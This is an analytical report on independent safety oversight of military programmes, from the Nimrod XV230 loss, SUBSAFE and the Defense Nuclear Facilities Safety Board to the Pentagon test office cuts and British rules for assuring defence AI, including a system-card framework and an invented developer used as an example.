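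A military safety body also has to allow for danger that comes with the job. The crew of a British aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 knew that someone might shoot at them, but not that their aircraft could spill fuel onto a hot pipe.

### Nimrod XV230 and the unread reports

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to look into the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

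The MOD had a good chance to find the danger before the crash. Between 2001 and 2005 it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, to identify anything that could cause a catastrophe and show how to deal with it. The work cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that built the aircraft, did the first two stages. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one from the duct, and deliberately kept the scale of the gaps from the MOD. The MOD's project team signed off the work without reading it carefully, and later rated the duct's fire risk "tolerable".

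The project also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting and endorsed BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". QinetiQ had the kind of access that AI assessors spend months negotiating for but didn't use it; Haddon-Cave's summary doesn't suggest that anybody had refused to show it the reports.

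QinetiQ's history may help to explain why. It came out of a government research agency that gave the MOD independent advice until ministers split the agency in 2001 and partly privatised it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*. After that, QinetiQ sold its advice to the MOD. But the MOD's own staff, who earned no fee, were just as careless. Nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The MOD was also trying to cut its logistics costs by a fifth in five years, and Haddon-Cave wrote in *XV230 Chapter 13* that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda".

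Haddon-Cave would have failed some tests of independence. Pennington notes that he had no statutory powers, worked on MOD premises and borrowed some of his staff from the ministry. Yet The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that he criticised ten people by name, including two former heads of defence logistics. He had a public task, a career outside defence and no further contract to win from the MOD.

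The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The most important one led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work in April 2010 under an air marshal and took over airworthiness regulation from several bodies in the Ministry of Defence.

One of the four rejected recommendations would have let the MAA decide whether to release an aircraft into service. Blackburn reports in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* that Bob Ainsworth, then defence secretary, told Parliament that the heads of the services must keep that responsibility and that the MAA would provide "full assurance". There is a decent argument for this, because a commander who can blame a regulator for a bad aircraft may think less carefully about flying it. But keeping the decision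 within the services left it with the people under most pressure to fly.

### How the US Navy certifies a submarine

After losing the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher*, the US Navy began giving its safety staff a say in whether a vessel could go to sea. *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board.

Nobody knows exactly why the submarine *Thresher* sank. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan (2003) told Congress that at least one of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints had probably failed and let water into the engine room. During *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of those joints with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, the submarine had more than 400 bad ones. The yard therefore had strong evidence of a serious problem,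 but pressure to keep to the schedule had discouraged further testing.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to return to the surface. U.S. Navy slides from 2012 describe a "separation of powers" between three offices. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets engineering standards, and a safety and quality office audits the work.

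Sullivan explained that the Navy can't certify a submarine without recorded evidence, however good the work was and whoever did it. If the record of one weld is missing shortly before a submarine is due to sail, the programme manager can't waive the requirement, even if certain that the welder did a good job. Somebody has to inspect the weld or do it again, unless the technical authority identifies the risk, judges it acceptable and approves an exception.

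SUBSAFE's auditors gain access easily because the Navy writes the programme's requirements into its shipbuilding contracts. They check a sample of the records and equipment on each new or overhauled submarine, and audit the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own engineering headquarters. No submarine leaves for sea trials until the technical authority and the safety office have approved its records and a senior official has signed the certificate. For a new submarine, that official is the executive in charge of the Navy's submarine-building programmes, so building and certification are not separate at the most senior level. But the official must confirm that everyone agrees and resolve any dissent before signing.

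The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. The record is still impressive, and better than that of any other body discussed here.

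SUBSAFE has had problems of its own. In the mid-1980s the Navy's reviewers found that past success had led to complacency and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety office only in 1985, 22 years into the programme, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* the next year added urgency to its reforms. Certification also depends on accurate records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted that she had for decades falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines.

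SUBSAFE has an advantage that is hard to copy. Many of the Navy's and contractors' designers and senior managers go to sea on each submarine's trials, so their own safety depends on the quality of the welds.

### The board that can only advise

The Department of Energy, a civilian department, makes and maintains America's nuclear warheads, and its secretary both operates and regulates the sites where this happens. Concern about the safety of workers and the public led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The Board investigates and makes formal recommendations, but it can't shut a plant or fine anyone. The energy secretary must reply publicly to the recommendations but may reject them, much as the Secretary of Transportation may reject the crash investigators' advice.

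The Board can only advise, so it depends heavily on the information it can get. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors were to deal with the Board. DNFSB's *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1* (2018) objects that the order exempted some staff from cooperating, excluded less hazardous facilities, limited access to drafts and internal deliberations, and narrowed the meaning of "public health and safety". A letter from DNFSB (2018) quotes the new definition, which covered only people beyond a site's boundary. Under that definition, an accident that could kill workers without releasing anything beyond the boundary might fall outside the Board's remit.

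The Board's technical director feared that it would lose access to about 70% of the facilities it oversaw, and to the documents that analyse each facility's hazards, according to Defense Daily's *Federal safety board details fears lost access nuclear weapons sites*. Without those documents, inspectors would have trouble knowing where to start.

DOE's concern about drafts was reasonable. Engineers may argue less openly with an overseer in the room, and the overseer may mistake a discarded idea for a plan. But an overseer who sees only final documents can give advice only after the decision, when it is hardest to change.

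The Board's Republican and Democratic members unanimously opposed the order. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) reports that one of them, Joyce Connery, said in April 2019 that DOE had kept Board staff out of meetings at one site twice in a row. Congress strengthened the Board's legal right of access that December, and DOE replaced the order in June 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the original order had imposed limits that weren't in the law. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) called for a written agreement because the revised order hadn't settled its concerns. DOE and the Board signed one in 2022.

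The agreement didn't last long in practice. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* reports that by October 2025 the Board had only one of its five members left. On 10 March 2026, DOE's leaders issued a memorandum of "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the Board. DOE's Nevada office then began denying the Board information on the basis of that memorandum, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In a letter of 29 April, DNFSB (2026) reminded the energy secretary that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access".

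In the first half of 2026, DOE explicitly denied eight of the Board's requests. Some denials ended access that the Board's staff had had for years, including to safety and operations meetings at the agency that runs the weapons programme, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The Board believes the 2022 agreement entitles it to attend those meetings. The Board had also not seen many of the safety directives that DOE was rewriting.

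Few assessors have a stronger formal right of access than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. But when the Department of Energy (DOE) refuses access, the Board's main remedy is to tell Congress, in a report it must send twice a year. Its report of 10 July 2026 also listed formal responses that DOE owed the Board and hadn't sent, so DOE's compliance with its duty to reply was weakening along with the Board's access.

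### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts of 2025

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after American rifles jammed in Vietnam and an expensive new anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office checks whether weapons work in combat-like conditions. The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. By law its director can see any Pentagon records needed for this work. A major weapon can't normally enter full production until the director has reported on it, but the secretary can go ahead even if the report is highly critical.

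The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation works inside the Pentagon, although the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nomination. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office drastically. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth argued that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

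Accounts of the staffing cut differ because Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts the people who worked in the testing office, while a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's figures for authorised posts.

| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including military | 94 | 46 | 51% |
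| Civilian staff | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 35% |

Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which had supplied much of its expertise.

Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that some former officials thought the staff cuts might weaken the Pentagon's second opinions without making weapons less safe, because the services would still test their own weapons. Others told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that the cuts could speed up the delivery of weapons but reduce independent oversight. A service that has spent ten years and billions of dollars on a weapon wants it to pass, so someone outside the service needs to be able to report that it failed.

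GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, is the best evidence of how the changes affected the office. GAO found that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The officials who follow individual weapons had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. These officials have an interest in getting more staff, but other findings don't depend on their opinion. For example, the end of the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

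Losing senior staff may have done as much harm as having fewer staff overall. Hegseth's reorganisation removed the civilian deputy directors, who ranked roughly with generals, and their replacements rank with colonels. GAO found that the senior posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

The services may also be bypassing the office. They run about 110 projects under a faster purchasing route meant for rapid prototypes, and in February 2026 only 15 were on DOT&E's list. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

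Congress has objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. Its defence act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, according to Warren's office. At the end of July, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were missing from its website, and on 12 August members of the House and Senate armed services committees demanded their return. By then, a year after losing most of its civilian posts, the office was studying its own workload.

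### What "independent" means in the British rules

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) revised its safety rules in September 2026, and they show how broadly the word "independent" can be applied. *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026) sets out three "lines of defence". If an army unit runs a live-firing exercise, the people in charge of it check their own arrangements first. Safety specialists elsewhere in the army, who are separate from the unit but under the same management, carry out the second check. The Defence Safety Authority, which the MOD formed in 2015 by merging the Military Aviation Authority with its other safety regulators, carries out the third.

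The Authority has "operational independence", meaning it takes no part in the activities it judges. It writes safety regulations, enforces them and investigates deaths and serious injuries. But it is part of the MOD, and its powers come from a charter it holds on the defence secretary's behalf. Anyone who objects to its enforcement can appeal up the chain of command, if necessary as far as the secretary. A director general who thinks a danger is being ignored in the normal channels can also go straight to the secretary. Both routes end with the secretary, who is responsible for military results as well as safety.

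The MOD's third line wouldn't meet the product testers' definition of independence, which requires freedom from the control of the organisation under examination. The MOD divides itself into four "Defence Areas", one of which is the armed forces, and requires the third line to be "totally independent of the Defence Area" it audits. This gives the third line meaningful separation from a general who wants an exercise to go ahead, but none from a minister who wants to save money. Haddon-Cave blamed pressure to save money for weakening the care of the Nimrod.

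The working arrangements resemble some of those in AI. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026), auditors should be independent of the activity they audit "whenever possible". They agree the scope beforehand but can follow evidence beyond it. The organisation under audit arranges the visits and normally provides an escort. This makes sense on a firing range, but a corporal may be reluctant to tell an auditor in front of the escort that the range is badly run. The auditors often act as consultants too, a combination that accountants treat as a hazard.

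The rules also recognise checks from outside the MOD, such as those by the Health and Safety Executive and the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. They say defence organisations "should" give these bodies timely information and access. The rules use "should" for good practice and "must" for duties. Outside regulators have their own legal powers, so the weaker wording matters less for them than for a body that relies on goodwill. Military operations are exempt even from the government's internal auditors.

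### An office inside or a body outside?

SUBSAFE is the strongest argument for putting the safety body inside the armed force. Its staff have clearances, know submarines and can withhold an approval before a submarine sails. An outsider would struggle to match any of this. In 2008 the coroner at the Nimrod inquest, who was independent of the MOD, recommended that it ground the fleet until it had made certain repairs, but the fleet kept flying. Haddon-Cave, who also strongly criticised the MOD, thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal test for acceptable risk and misidentified the likely source of the fuel.

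But SUBSAFE has worked under admirals who wanted it to work. DOT&E shows what can happen to an internal office when the person at the top wants to shrink it. Hegseth couldn't abolish the office, because Congress had created it by law, but he could remove most of its staff with a memorandum. The MAA's successor has only a charter, so a hostile minister could weaken it even more easily.

Outside bodies face this danger too. Of the main bodies in these four cases, the DNFSB is the furthest from the organisation it examines, yet it has lost access twice in eight years. It also relies on the president to nominate its members, and vacancies have reduced it to one person. QinetiQ was a separate company, but that did not protect the crew of XV230.

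Outsiders have been much better at exposing problems than at preventing them. GAO documented the restrictions on the DNFSB and the damage at DOT&E, and Haddon-Cave exposed the unread reports. Neither could order a remedy, but both could publish without the approval of the people they criticised. An internal office can find this difficult, as the missing annual reports suggest.

These cases therefore support having an inside office that can withhold approval, and an outside body that reports to the legislature on whether the office still has the staff and access to do so. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as two of them are well known because people died. If the inside office becomes weak, a dangerous submarine can sail, and nobody may learn of the weakness unless the outside body is strong enough to find it. Even a good outside report is of little use unless the legislature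 acts on it. Six weeks after GAO described the state of the Pentagon's test office, members of Congress were still writing letters asking for the office's staff to be restored.

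## Who outside the chain of command checks military AI?

The US Navy can demand a submarine's weld records because it writes its safety requirements into its shipbuilding contracts. A defence ministry that buys AI may have no comparable right and may never have dealt with the company that trained the model inside the product.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, trains a model that recognises objects in images. A prime contractor, the company that signs the main contract with a defence ministry, builds the model into a tool that searches drone footage for missile launchers. The ministry's acquisition office buys the tool, and an army intelligence unit uses it. An outside assessor could gain access at any of these four points.

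| Where the assessor enters | What it could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How Halden trained the model and where the model fails | The army's footage and targets |
| Prime contractor | Whether the finished tool works with the drone's camera | Halden's training records |
| Acquisition office | Whether the companies' evidence meets the contract | Anything the contract doesn't oblige them to hand over |
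| Operating unit | How often analysts catch the tool's mistakes | Why the tool makes them |

The people who use a tool partly determine how much harm its mistakes do. In a talk recorded in MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that a false output does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. If the tool mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, an analyst with ten minutes to study the footage may notice, but one with ten seconds probably won't. An assessor who tests only the model can't find out how much time the analysts have.

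### Why nobody sees the whole system

In the example, the ministry has no contract with Halden. The prime contractor may hold only an ordinary licence for the model, which would give it no right of inspection to pass on. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) examines this kind of problem for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It draws on 2023 interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives. It finds that suppliers often withhold information to protect trade secrets, and are reluctant to disclose their training data because of copyright concerns.

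The ministry also withholds information from its suppliers. Under British policy, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If the army trains Halden's model further on secret footage, Halden's engineers can't examine the result without security clearance, even though they may be best able to explain its mistakes. An assessor would therefore need Halden's consent to see how it made the model and the ministry's consent to see how soldiers use it.

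### What British policy requires

The rule on classified models comes from MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It covers AI that MOD develops or buys for a defence need, from software that identifies objects in surveillance images to language models for personnel work. Search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools are exempt.

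A project team must assess the ethical risks at the start, including possible physical harm and unfair bias. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of MOD's most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
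| Moderate or minor | The command or agency responsible, which can delegate the decision |

The rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team judges its launcher-finding tool a major risk on its own but a moderate one if an analyst checks every alert. If the analysts are too busy to check, the risk is still major, but the project has already gone to the lower level for approval. An outsider could usefully test that assumption beforehand, but the directive doesn't require this.

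Within a project, it does require a separate team to verify a machine-learning model, using data that the developers haven't used to train or test it. Large or ethically risky projects "should" also have an independent ethics check, so this is good practice rather than a duty. The verifiers and ethics checkers can both work for MOD.

MOD requires suppliers to show that they are competent and, if they use another company's software, to argue convincingly that the product is still trustworthy. But the directive says only that contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms, so in the example the prime contractor might have to vouch for Halden's model without having seen how Halden trained it. MOD warns its teams that they may need to do extra assurance work themselves when a supplier's evidence falls short.

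The directive makes outside help compulsory only when a part of MOD lacks the skills for an AI project. That part must then bring in an external organisation to supervise its staff and build their competence. The organisation is there to help MOD and has no duty to report to anyone else.

The MOD described JSP 936 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it published the directive in November 2024. It promised to review the directive at least every two years, and by December 2025 officials were already asking outside experts how to update it.

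### The officers who answer for AI

Each of the MOD's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 had done so, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The officer makes sure the organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to raise concerns, but doesn't test or certify any system. Every year the organisation must give the Second Permanent Secretary a statement about its use of AI, with auditable evidence.

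The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the early statements. It describes responsible AI in defence as at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem across the statements. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most had sought outside advice or criticism while developing AI. They also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms with suppliers.

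This is fairly candid for an official report, but readers can't check much of it. MOD concludes that the level of oversight matches the amount of AI in use, but doesn't say how many systems it runs, how it rated their risks or whether anyone stopped one. It also promises to act on the report's recommendations but doesn't list them.

Independent interviews from the same period broadly support the official account. Interviewees in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature", though some saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses the safety of technology in general.

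The officers' position limits their independence. Each officer belongs to the organisation under scrutiny and is responsible both for helping it adopt AI and for governing its use. If the Army's leaders badly want a tool, the Army's officer may find it hard to oppose them.

### AI that can affect how an aircraft flies

Military aviation has a stronger check because its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, is separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft. MOD created the Authority after the Nimrod disaster. The Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, dated 10 October 2025, explains how the regulator will treat AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features.

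For a certified aircraft, the applicant should ask the Authority to agree on how to show that the AI is safe. The same applies to AI in military air traffic control, such as a program that warns controllers of a possible collision. For drones that don't need certification, the Authority recommends early discussions. The amount of scrutiny depends partly on the danger to other people.

The Authority advises teams to begin with models that stay fixed after training. A system that keeps adjusting itself in flight would be much harder to certify, because it might no longer behave like the version that passed the tests. The Authority also suggests using conventional software to keep the AI within safe limits. For example, a simple program could block any command from the AI that would take the aircraft below 500 feet.

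The notice warns that nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions. A regulator might, for example, want 95% confidence that a model causes fewer than one dangerous failure in a million flying hours. Even in the simple case where failures occur at random and at a steady rate, testers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A simulator could speed this up, but only if its conditions closely resembled real ones.

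The Authority therefore wants evidence of how the AI performs and also of how the developer built it. A company applying for approval will struggle to supply that evidence if the developer won't share its records.

The notice is guidance and creates no new duties, but the Authority can use its existing certification process to press for answers. The notice isn't specifically meant to cover AI for logistics or office work, and the launcher-finding tool would probably fall outside it too, because a mistake in reading footage wouldn't make the drone crash.

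### Which checks come from outside the ministry?

| Check | Outside the project team? | Outside MOD? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification team | Outside the group that developed the model | Not necessarily |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Usually | No |
| Military Aviation Authority | Yes | No |
| AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Yes | Most members, but not the chair |
| Contractor that runs tests | Yes | Yes, but MOD pays it |
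| House of Commons Defence Committee | Yes | Yes |

The ethics panel, which MOD set up in 2021, has a good mix of outsiders. Those at its December 2025 meeting included academics, a senior engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns to reduce harm from weapons. But the panel advises on policy and has no part in approving systems. Its previous meeting was in February, before a major defence review and a reorganisation of MOD, and members asked to meet more often.

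An official chairs the panel. In February it was the Second Permanent Secretary, according to minutes published by MOD (2025), and JSP 936 lets whoever holds that post approve most of the riskiest AI projects. The panel can therefore speak directly to someone with authority, though the same person controls the discussion.

QinetiQ, a contractor, tests and evaluates equipment at 16 MOD sites under a long-term agreement, according to Karner and colleagues. About twenty years ago, it endorsed the Nimrod safety work without reading the reports, but that is weak evidence about its testing now.

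The House of Commons Defence Committee is the only body in the table clearly independent of MOD. Its *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* gives its remit as examining MOD's spending, administration and policy. Members of Parliament can ask why MOD lacks qualified staff, but they are unlikely to measure how often a particular tool mistakes a lorry for a launcher. MOD can invite or hire an outsider to measure this, but JSP 936 gives no outsider a right to do so before soldiers use the tool.

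### The American arrangement

In the United States, the armed services run most tests of their own weapons, and the Pentagon office that oversees the tests lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but these officials all work for the Pentagon or the armed forces.

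The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, so it is outside the military chain of command. In November 2024, under its earlier name, it formed a task force with the Defense Department and other agencies to test AI models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing whether a model could help an attacker is different from testing whether soldiers can rely on it. An American buyer might learn a lot about Halden's model from the centre's results, but checking the launcher-finding tool would also require the military's footage and observations of the analysts at work.

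### A card for the whole system

Powell and Oswald's framework is meant to combine what the supplier and the buyer know in one document, which they call a system card. Developers already publish "model cards", short descriptions of a model and its limits. But these often leave out the software around the model, and suppliers tend to use them to promote their products.

The supplier and the government customer would ideally fill in the system card together. It has six parts:

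1. A summary, including who completed the card and who will review it. These must be different people.
2. The system's purpose, the legal basis for using it, and whether the customer considered doing the job without AI.
3. The supply chain, including where the data, models, hardware and computing power came from.
4. Performance and security, with test results and the reasons for choosing those tests.
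5. Ethical questions, such as fairness and privacy.
6. Plans for training users, monitoring the system and updating the card.

The fourth part could have prevented a misunderstanding about Halden's model. Suppose the launcher-finding tool examines 10,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. It finds 90 of the launchers but also raises false alarms on 495 (5%) of the other images. The supplier can truthfully claim that the tool is 95% accurate, because it judged 9,495 images correctly. But only about 15% of its alarms are real. The card includes this percentage, called precision, and also recall, the share of launchers that the tool finds.

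Suppliers won't always volunteer such figures, so Powell and Oswald want contracts to require them. Their suggested terms would let the customer, or an independent assessor, carry out audits and spot checks. To protect its code, the supplier could have a trusted third party hold it for inspection. The supplier would also have to document where its data came from, report and fix faults, and preserve a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred. A lawyer who works in law enforcement told them that "contract is king". But the terms would bind only the company that signs them, so in the launcher example the prime contractor would need matching promises from Halden.

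Reviewers then have to understand the evidence. They might need to know statistics to question the accuracy claim, surveillance law to judge whether the army may use the footage, and intelligence work to recognise that 495 false alarms would overwhelm the analysts. Few people know all three, so Powell and Oswald's interviewees generally favoured a group with mixed expertise. They also warned that such groups were hard to staff and might not have time to review every system. Powell and Oswald suggest borrowing specialists from other government bodies, including what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

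Most interviewees did not think independent oversight bodies were essential to the process. Powell and Oswald still warn against officials assessing their own work, and propose temporary staff from industry as one safeguard. These staff would bring useful knowledge, but some might be judging a future employer's product.

### Did anyone adopt the framework?

Powell and Oswald recommended in January 2024 that national security bodies and suppliers try the system card on real cases. It is unclear whether any did. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, an entry in a government catalogue of assurance methods, describes the framework's benefits but names no organisation that uses it. It also says the method needs a lot of expertise and depends on suppliers that may not want to share information. Two years after the framework appeared, Karner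 and colleagues, most of them at the same institute, quoted its definition of assurance but reported no trial of it.

An intelligence agency could have adopted the card without announcing it. Similar but simpler methods are certainly in use. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, created a system called Bailo that stores model cards and puts each through a technical review and a policy review. Bailo is older than the framework, which drew on it. MOD's early guidance for JSP 936 also included a model card template.

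### Why outside assessors are wanted but scarce

Karner and colleagues' study, supported by a centre at Imperial College London, is the best available account of why defence and security bodies hire outside assessors. It draws on published material and 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. The sample is small, and the study doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. Because the study was also meant to help the assurance industry grow, it focuses more on obstacles to hiring assessors than on reasons to do without them.

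The main reason for hiring outside assurance bodies is a lack of skilled staff. Several interviewees called outside services "critical" to defence because the MOD can't do all the work itself. Some intelligence agencies, which adopted AI early and trained their own specialists, need outsiders only for a few technical tests. Officials also want someone other than the seller to check a product. British police forces, for example, had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias.

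Assessors have trouble meeting this demand because they often can't see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system. A firm that doesn't know whether a tool will search desert or forest may test it on the wrong images. Official guidance tends to be too general to set a pass mark. Interviewees found JSP 936 useful for starting conversations about assurance but wanted more detail. Skills are also mismatched, since many assurance companies concentrate on frontier AI while defence uses many other kinds.

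Short contracts make assurance work risky for small companies. A start-up might spend a year getting staff cleared and building a secure test facility, and then the customer might end the project after a pilot. Much of the money for autonomous systems in British defence was not due until 2027. Customers with secret work also tend to return to the few companies they have already vetted, which makes it harder for new assessors to gain experience.

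Some officials distrust outside assessors as well as outside AI. One told Karner and colleagues that a process entirely "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable nor trustworthy. Another interviewee described a compromise in which the government sets the standard, companies test against it, and the government or another assessor verifies their results. This could work well for the launcher-finding tool, because the army could hold back some secret footage for the final check.

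But that final check would need people who understand the tests, and a shortage of them is the main reason for hiring outsiders. The same shortage makes it hard for officials to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Certification might help, and the British government is working on a professional scheme for AI assurance. But the certifying body would need enough knowledge of defence to judge the assessors and enough staff with clearance to see the work.
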